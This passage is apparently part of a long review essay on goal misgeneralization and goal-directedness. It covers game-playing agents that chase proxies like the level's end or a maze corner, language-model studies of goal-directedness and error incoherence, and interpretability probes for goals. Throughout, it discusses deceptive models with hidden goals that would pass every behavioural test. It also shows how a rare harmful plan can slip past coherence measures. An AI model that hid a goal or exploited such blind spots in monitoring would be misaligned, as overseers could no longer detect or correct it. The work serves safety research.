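Inspecting a network's internals also has limits. Srivastava calculates how many samples an evaluator with a probe needs to estimate a model's risk in real use. The number grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the probe's quality, so halving the quality quadruples the number of samples. The evaluator with the probe may also sample inputs from real use, which the evaluator without one may not, so its advantage does not come only from the probe. The network's internals may also have more than one reasonable interpretation.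 Shah and colleagues suggest interpretability tools because a deceptive model must in some sense know that its actions are not what people intended, and the tools might find that knowledge. For the same reason, they suggest using other models to help evaluate it, ideally ones that share its weights or activations and so can access that knowledge.

### Unverified claims and false ones

If the tests that developers can run do not distinguish A1 from A2, then "this model has the intended goal" and "this model is deceptive" are both unverified, but that does not make either claim false. Shah and colleagues say their account of goal misgeneralization shows that training could produce either the intended goal or another one, but does not predict which. They also say their examples provide little information about how common the problem is, because they designed many of them to produce it.

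Passing every test is still some evidence that a model has the intended goal. Suppose that before testing, developers think there is a 90% chance that a model has the intended goal, a 9% chance that it has an unintended goal that the tests would reveal, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive and would pass every test. If it passes them all, the chance that it has the intended goal rises to $90/91$, or about 98.9%. The chance that it is deceptive also rises, but only to about 1.1%. The developers are right to be reassured, but they have no less reason to worry about deception. Good behaviour is not a sign of deception either, since an honest model would behave just as well.

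I think the burden of proof therefore lies with whoever makes a claim. Someone who says that a model is hiding a goal needs more evidence than the fact that a deceptive model would behave the same way. A clean record is not enough to show that a model has the intended goal, as its developer might claim, if a deceptive model would have the same record. People who say only that they don't know have less to prove, although they may still have to decide whether to use the system.

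Whether to deploy a system that might have a hidden goal depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A 1% chance of a hidden goal hardly matters in a video game, but it may be intolerable in a system that runs a power grid. Since the developer chooses to deploy the system and other people bear much of the risk, it seems fair to expect the developer to show that it is safe enough. It would be unreasonable to demand proof from behaviour alone that the system has no hidden goal, because even an honest system could not pass that test.

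A developer can meet a more reasonable standard without settling what the goal is. Srivastava lists design constraints, guarantees from training, and monitoring during use as safeguards alongside interpretability. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping many models that fit the training data and letting people decide when the models disagree, though they warn that requiring all the models to agree may be too cautious. A scheduling system built this way would often have to ask Alice where she wants to meet, which might annoy her, but its developer wouldn't need to know in advance whether its training had been about restaurants or about her preferences.

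## Behavioural experiments on game-playing agents

Games are convenient for testing claims about goals because the experimenter writes the reward and can rebuild the levels. The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks came from a few small games that Langosco and colleagues modified in 2021. Their CoinRun agents ran past a coin that was no longer at the end of the level, a behaviour with several possible explanations. In most of the follow-up experiments, researchers changed the levels so that each possible goal would lead to different moves.

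### How often the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the end and some with it at a random spot. They counted reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In a similar experiment, Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to collect it anywhere.

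Networks of this kind can therefore learn to collect the coin quite easily. Even the original agents may have had some tendency to go for it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and agents that had never seen the coin moved during training missed it slightly less often than this estimate. The tendency must have been weak, since Shah and colleagues found almost no difference in their version.

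An agent can keep relying on a proxy after training even if the proxy only roughly matched the goal during training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on levels where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

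*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a mathematical reason why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that every level pays between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

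$$\alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha) \times 0 = \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.02, training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible average may leave the proxy in place, depending on what is easy for the network to learn. In two of the three grid games the study tested, ordinary training produced misgeneralizing agents until the goals differed in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

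The same study tried to find the informative levels automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so a program that keeps returning to high-regret levels will show it many such levels. The strongest version of this program used the exact best possible scores and made edited copies of useful levels. Training with this version was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

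A weaker version had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own results. It did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests, probably because the agents rarely got a high score by chance, so the estimate was too low. The approach is attractive because nobody has to guess the proxy in advance. But it needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to produce them, so it would not help with situations that developers cannot create.

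### The permeable wall

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the end wall takes the same path as one that just moves right, because the wall stops the character. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went straight through and kept moving right.

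This favours "move right" over "go to the wall", but less strongly than the count suggests. In training, touching the coin beside the wall ended the level, so the agent never had to learn to stop there. It also started every level on the left, so it never had to approach the wall from the right. An agent that had learned to head for the wall might therefore have overshot it.

The agent's network has two outputs, and they point to different goals. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves the algorithm reinforces. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding a coin to the image made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate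 typically peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept the character moving.

Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. The actor's and critic's outputs can disagree because the actor does not use the critic's output to choose a move. In a planning agent like PlaNet, by contrast, an error in the reward model directly changes what the agent does. The CoinRun critic evaluates situations, but its evaluations no longer guide the agent's behaviour after training, so it is a poor candidate for an internally represented goal. The actor guides behaviour, but the wall test cannot show whether it evaluates outcomes.

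The mismatch also means that correcting the critic might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the intended values.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved their performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never weighed the coin against the end of the level.

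### Colour, shape and luck

In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to it. Whether this is misgeneralization depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines or yellow objects, since pursuing either would have earned the same reward in training.

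Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find the cause of the preference for the gem. They first noticed that shrinking the original game's picture to the agent's input size made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. This alone could have explained the preference. They then built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

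The experimenters then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, though others still chose the gem.

The explanation seems to be how computers encode colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can use either to find a yellow line. A green line looks much like the line it learned to find if the agent relies on the green grid, while the yellow gem is the closer match if it relies on the red grid. In a test on plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow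 gem and the red line. The rest is unexplained, and at least one agent seemed to respond to shape as well.

"It prefers colour to shape" described the original test fairly but poorly predicted what would happen with a green line. A hypothesis about colour channels was better, but most people who watched the agent play would not think of it.

Training can also produce very unusual agents by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still being highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of getting one like it. Finding the same proxy in several training runs, as Langosco and colleagues did, is therefore good evidence about what the training procedure usually produces, but weaker evidence about any particular untested agent.

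### Goals that lie on a spectrum

A misgeneralized goal is easiest to identify when the agent pursues it all the time. Langosco and colleagues came close to this in a game where an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, with rewards only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

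The keys the agent had already collected appeared in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach these pictures of keys, leaving chests unopened. This fits the as-if goal of collecting keys, but it also suggests a cruder explanation, such as a tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is harder to name. It earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn nothing but destroy any monster that runs into them. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, these agents kept collecting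 shields they no longer needed and got fewer apples than agents trained on long games.

But the agents did not always collect shields. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would have done well in the short games, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring them, and the agents ended up somewhere in between. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on games of 200.

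It is awkward to attribute a goal to an agent in such intermediate cases. Shah and colleagues want a misgeneralizing model to be nearly perfect at some non-trivial task, and an agent that partly neglects apples for useless shields is not perfect at collecting either. An observer can say that the agent values both and choose weights that match its behaviour. That description may predict the next game well, but freely adjustable weights could fit almost any division of effort between apples and shields.

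A wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from ignorance, as another example shows. An agent earns a point for every tree it chops down, and new trees grow more slowly when few are left. As it learned to chop faster, the agent usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. Shah and colleagues interpret the agent as pursuing a misgeneralized goal, chopping as fast as possible, during the period when it destroyed the forest. An agent whose goal was to collect as much wood as possible in the long run, but which had not yet learned how trees grow back, would have cut down the forest too. The later recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because further training could have changed the agent's goal or its understanding.

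An agent may also switch between goals. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where they could explicitly specify only some goals to the agent. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and their choice of goal was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine it.

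*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes agents whose goal may depend on where the cheese is. The experiment kept the walls of one maze fixed and moved only the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese in certain positions and failed in others, and better training increased the number of positions in which they succeeded. An average score would hide this pattern. An agent that goes for the cheese in 60% of levels may seek it unreliably throughout the maze, or it may seek it reliably in some parts of the maze and seek the corner in the rest. These two possibilities give different predictions for any particular level.

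### Following the wrong partner

The agent that followed a misleading partner around a course of coloured spheres is a more natural example, because other researchers had trained it for a different purpose, to learn from watching others. The partner in training always visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to follow it and remember the route.

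When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with a partner that went the wrong way, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have detected the problem. But it had never encountered such a partner in training, so it had been given no reason to stop following one when the penalties began. The researchers who built the agent suggest training it with a wider range of partners.

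We have more reason here than in CoinRun to expect that the network represents what the agent follows, because its trainers rewarded the agent for visiting spheres and also had it predict where the partner was. The prediction task should have made the network more likely to keep track of the partner, although the agent never earned a reward for following. But the behaviour does not show whether the agent predicts where following will lead, since a simple rule of staying close to the partner would take it to the same wrong spheres.

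Shah and colleagues also apply their definition outside games. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model often asked a question like "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The misgeneralized goal is to ask at least one question, but the model may simply have been continuing the pattern in the examples.

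### Predicting preferences from training

Most of these experiments tested one or two candidate goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured the preferences of 108 maze agents across a large set of objects. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the objects included some colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

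They wanted to know whether an agent's choices were coherent, in the sense that one score per object could predict them. If object A has score $s_A$ and object B has score $s_B$, the probability of choosing A should be

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

An agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should therefore choose A over C about 88% of the time. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Yet scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object would be chosen more often in 89.73% of the others.

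Shape generally mattered more than colour in these agents, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young used different images and a different network, so the two findings need not conflict. But neither supports a general rule about which feature a game-playing agent will follow.

Goals from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is valuable enough. If all features are equally easy to learn, the change for each of the goal's two features is

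$$\Delta w = \frac{T - v}{2},$$

where $v$ is the goal's current value and $T$ is the value at which training stops changing it. Suppose that $T$ is 1 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to "red" and 0.25 to "cross". An agent like this would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though the last thing it learned to fetch was a cross.

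In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than this example might suggest. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. This is a real weakness, given how much the random seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, although the large number of related sequences partly makes up for it.

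These results strengthen the case for attributing as-if goals to such agents, because the attributions predict choices between objects the agents never saw in training. But an agent could produce these results without representing an outcome. A network would have the same kind of coherent preferences if it responded more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others and moved towards whatever produced the strongest response.

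Mazes offer somewhat better evidence of planning than CoinRun does, since a mouse often has to move away from the corner to reach it. A rule like "go up and right" would soon leave it stuck behind a wall. But a network could find its way either by comparing whole routes or by recognising familiar arrangements of corridors, and success in ordinary mazes doesn't show which it is doing. A more direct test would include a tempting first move that cuts the agent off from something it otherwise prefers. The game with the surplus keys is the closest to such a test, because fetching them delays the reward from the remaining chests. The agent fetched them anyway, so it was not planning well for chests, but it may have been planning for keys or not planning at all.

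## Behavioural experiments on language models

An experimenter can tell a language model what goal to pursue, which was not possible with the CoinRun agent. This makes it easier to say what the model should be doing, but a model that falls short may lack the ability, fail to use the ability it has, or be pursuing something else as well.

### Using the ability it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. MEG gives a clumsy agent a low score even if the agent does its best. Everitt and colleagues instead compare what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it used all its ability:

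$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the result on the task. A score of 1 means the model uses its ability fully, and 0 means it does no better than random actions. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had misjudged its ability.

The tasks take place in a text-based world of blocks. In the simplest one, the model has to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues estimate what the model would achieve if it made full use of its ability.

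1. In separate runs, ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors.
2. Take the true heights from a run of the tower task and add errors drawn at random from those records. This gives the heights as the model would judge them if it measured as carefully as it did in the separate runs.
3. Pick the two blocks that seem tallest and add up their true heights.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average. Do the same for two blocks picked at random.

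I calculate that two blocks chosen at random from the four have an average combined height of 15 cm, while the tallest two average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is $1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$. A less skilful model that could average only 16.2 cm would score 1 for equally tall towers.

The second task gives the model the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The third task also requires it to build the towers, but 20% of its actions go wrong at random and 20% of the status updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with the noisy measurements.

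Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None fully used its ability on the simplest task or the combined one, although Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short by so little that the difference may be due to chance. A forum post on the study, *GDM paper*, gives these two models scores above 95% and GPT-4 a score above 70%. It calls the measure mostly saturated, so a later model could hardly score higher even if it were much more goal-directed.

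Models often performed below their ability because they measured too little. They took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its ability allowed.

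The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model rather than a quirk of one task. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that includes it. If the model doesn't make a full effort on the small task either, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. The opposite mistake is to treat inability as a lack of goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a grid-world study, raises this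 risk for behavioural measures in general.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have tuned their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may therefore be only weakly directed towards any goal, or it may be trading tower height for a shorter answer. Letting a single short command return fifty readings could distinguish these explanations. If the model used the command consistently, brevity would be a better explanation than weak goal-directedness.

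A high score is weak evidence against goal misgeneralization, because a model pursuing a proxy could get one too. A high score also does not show that a model would hide a goal. *GDM paper* suggests that scheming requires a different kind of goal-directedness, more closely related to instrumental reasoning.

### Errors that change from run to run

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far this is true of language models' mistakes. They ran each model many times on the same question and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average:

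$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If a CoinRun agent takes the same path past the coin every time it plays a given level, all its error on that level is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. If a model's answers vary but their average is correct, its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested the language models Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, the last in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They normally took at least 30 samples per question. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and programming tasks in which unit tests check the code (SWE-bench). They also asked the models about topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their training objective.

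On all these tasks, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not have this effect and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning by itself therefore does not seem to make errors inconsistent.

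The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They found a clearer trend when they trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

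They also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but is usually impractical for a system that acts in the world, because many actions cannot be undone and retried.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, goal misgeneralization would account for less of the danger than many arguments about catastrophe assume.

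### What the error measurements leave open

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why errors become less consistent. They also note that their method needs a known right answer, so it cannot detect a hidden goal in an open-ended task. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in capable models with badly specified objectives.

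Goal misgeneralization is a form of bias, but a test can detect it only if the proxy and the intended goal lead to different answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not choose their exam questions for this purpose. A model that aims to give whatever answer graders expect will usually give the same answer to a chemistry question as a truthful model. The results therefore show that many mistakes on these tasks are inconsistent, but they provide little evidence about how a model would behave when its proxy and its intended goal call for different actions. A deceptive model that behaved well in every test would make no relevant errors to measure.

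The paper drew several criticisms online. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accepts that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, but disputes the claims about model size, arguing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. The post also points out that a small network strays from an optimizer's path because it lacks ability, so its straying is not evidence about misaligned goals.

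The post also objects to the word "incoherence", because a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. A reply from the paper's side concedes that the word caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. It suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and distinguishes this from whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", but still concludes that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will probably not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal.

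*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible cause unrelated to the models could also explain the results. Faulty answer keys are one possibility. If the key to an easy question is wrong, a good model will give the right answer every time and be marked wrong every time, which counts as pure bias. As models improve, they make fewer real errors on easy questions, so faulty keys account for a larger share of the measured errors and make them look more consistent. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. Faulty keys would not explain why longer runs on the same question are less consistent, which I think is the study's strongest result. But *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* warns that even there, the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

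*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and questions why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replies that this seems a much better position to be in. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict superintelligent systems' behaviour better than thought experiments do. I agree that such a model sounds safer than most, but mainly because it makes so few errors. The remaining errors could still be dangerous, depending on what the model does when it makes them.

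### A harmful plan in one run out of five

To take an example of my own, suppose a model faces a task with one right answer. It gives that answer in four out of five runs, and in the rest it competently carries out the same harmful plan each time.

Hägele and colleagues describe several ways of dividing error into bias and variance. In the 0/1 measure, bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the chance that a run's answer differs from the most common one. Here the most common answer is right, so the bias is 0, and the variance and the error are both 0.2. All the error therefore comes from variance, and the model's error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues do not calculate error-incoherence with this measure, because its bias and variance do not add up properly over many questions, but the definitions give a clear result for one question.

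The Brier measure, which they do use, treats each answer as a list of probabilities. The right answer is $(1, 0)$, the harmful plan is $(0, 1)$ and the model's average is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The calculation is then

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.8)^2 + (0-0.2)^2 = 0.08,$$

$$\text{variance} = 0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 1.28 = 0.32.$$

The total error is 0.40, so error-incoherence is $0.32/0.40 = 0.8$. The main measure, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, is almost exactly 1 if the model always states its answer with certainty.

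The next table compares this model with two others on the Brier measure.

| Behaviour over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 4 runs out of 5, otherwise the same harmful plan | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Right in 4 runs out of 5, otherwise one of three mistakes at random | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Right in 1 run out of 5, otherwise the same harmful plan | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

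The first model has a plan and the second makes assorted mistakes, yet their scores are close. The first and third models carry out the same plan, but their scores differ widely because the third does so more often. If a model's only error is one particular plan, its error-incoherence on this measure equals the share of runs in which it behaves well.

High error-incoherence therefore shows that a model behaves differently from one run to the next, but not that its actions within a run lack a common purpose. Researchers could test for a common purpose by checking whether the actions within each failed run serve a single outcome.

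Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, finding that the measure sometimes gives results that contradict intuition. When they applied conventional measures of consistency to Hägele and colleagues' raw data, most showed the opposite trend.

Inconsistency between runs can still make some plans harder to carry out. If a plan needs ten separate runs to each carry out a part, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of doing so, all ten will do so about once in ten million attempts. A plan that fits into a single run avoids this problem. As developers let models work for longer in one run, a model's ability to complete a harmful plan depends less on consistency between runs.

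### Preferences between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had given the models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

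They then tested whether one set of utilities could account for a model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. Brown and Young's scores for maze agents rest on much the same idea.

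The utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Goldstein argues that next-word predictors must have preferences that run in a circle, and Mazeika and colleagues also looked for these. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the experimenters asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these are disturbing. For instance, they infer from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

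Graham and colleagues offer another explanation for such results. A model with no preference between two countries still has to name one, and weak cues such as associations with the countries' names may decide which. They cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who added a neutral option and found that GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The lack of cycles does not rule this explanation out. If the model has a bias of fixed strength toward each country's name, and answers with the name it is more biased toward, its choices will form a consistent ranking even if it would decline to choose when allowed. The inferred utilities could still predict the model's answers when it must choose "A" or "B", but they would poorly predict what it does when it can decline.

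Graham and colleagues also summarise three replies from 2026. Ajayi and colleagues made controlled edits to the options models chose between. A model that picks A over B should still pick A when A has more of whatever made it attractive, but models at every level of capability often did not. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences do not predict its behaviour on real tasks.

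The last two findings matter most for goal misgeneralization because they suggest that these preferences are not stable across contexts and may not guide the models' actions. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence of order in the answers to one kind of question. The museum question is a little closer to a test of action, but the model still only has to say what it would do.

### Coherence in models of 2026

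Graham and colleagues' own experiment includes 2026 models such as Anthropic's Fable. A coherent model might vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent. To exclude both reasons, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. The models could answer in their own words and could decline to take sides. After 20 answers to each question, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

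If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the model's incoherence on that question is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The score is 0 when all 20 answers to a question are compatible and 0.69 when they split evenly between two incompatible positions. The frontier models averaged 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for between 71% and 94% of the questions. Several checks, including a second judge and a method of grouping answers without a judge, supported the way the answers were sorted.

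These results make it less plausible that frontier models are generally erratic, but they are not evidence of goals. A lookup table with one sensible answer to each question would score a perfect 0. Graham and colleagues designed the test to avoid calling a coherent model incoherent, and they do not claim that it proves frontier models coherent. The test could easily miss a rare plan. By my calculation, a model that adopts a harmful plan in one run out of five on a single question scores about 0.50 on that question, which adds only 0.003 to its average over 175 questions. If it adopts the plan in one run out of a hundred, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 answers to that question will show it.

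Graham and colleagues also tested models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow sets of bad or slanted examples. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI and sometimes describe them as having misaligned goals. These models' average incoherence was 0.10 to 0.85 higher than the frontier models'. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were.

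That second answer is hard to explain if the model has adopted Hitler's identity and goals. A tendency to bring up Hitler in response to many kinds of question explains both answers better. Some of the incoherence may come from damage to the models' general ability, since the two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Adding ordinary examples to the training data restored normal coherence in models trained on politically slanted economics answers, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials. Researchers who want to study a stable misaligned goal may therefore need to train on a broader mix of data and check that the model still has the same goal when they ask again.

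## Looking for goals inside game-playing networks

A mouse that keeps running to the corner of a maze may choose its moves because they lead there, or it may have a set of habits that happen to end there. Its route fits both accounts, so some researchers have looked inside the network. A network that represents a goal should pass three tests:

1. Researchers can read the target from the network's activations.
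2. The network uses that information to choose its actions.
3. When researchers change the information, the agent heads for the new target they predicted.

The first test is too easy on its own. A network given a picture of the maze will carry information about most things in it, so a probe on the network's activations has to outperform a probe on the picture itself. The third test requires more than a change in behaviour, because damage to almost any part of a network can change where an agent goes. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, since a network may hold the same information in several places. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that replacing a language model's activations at single layers never changed its next move in a grid world in 456 attempts. This may only mean that no single layer determines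 the move.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In later mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network.

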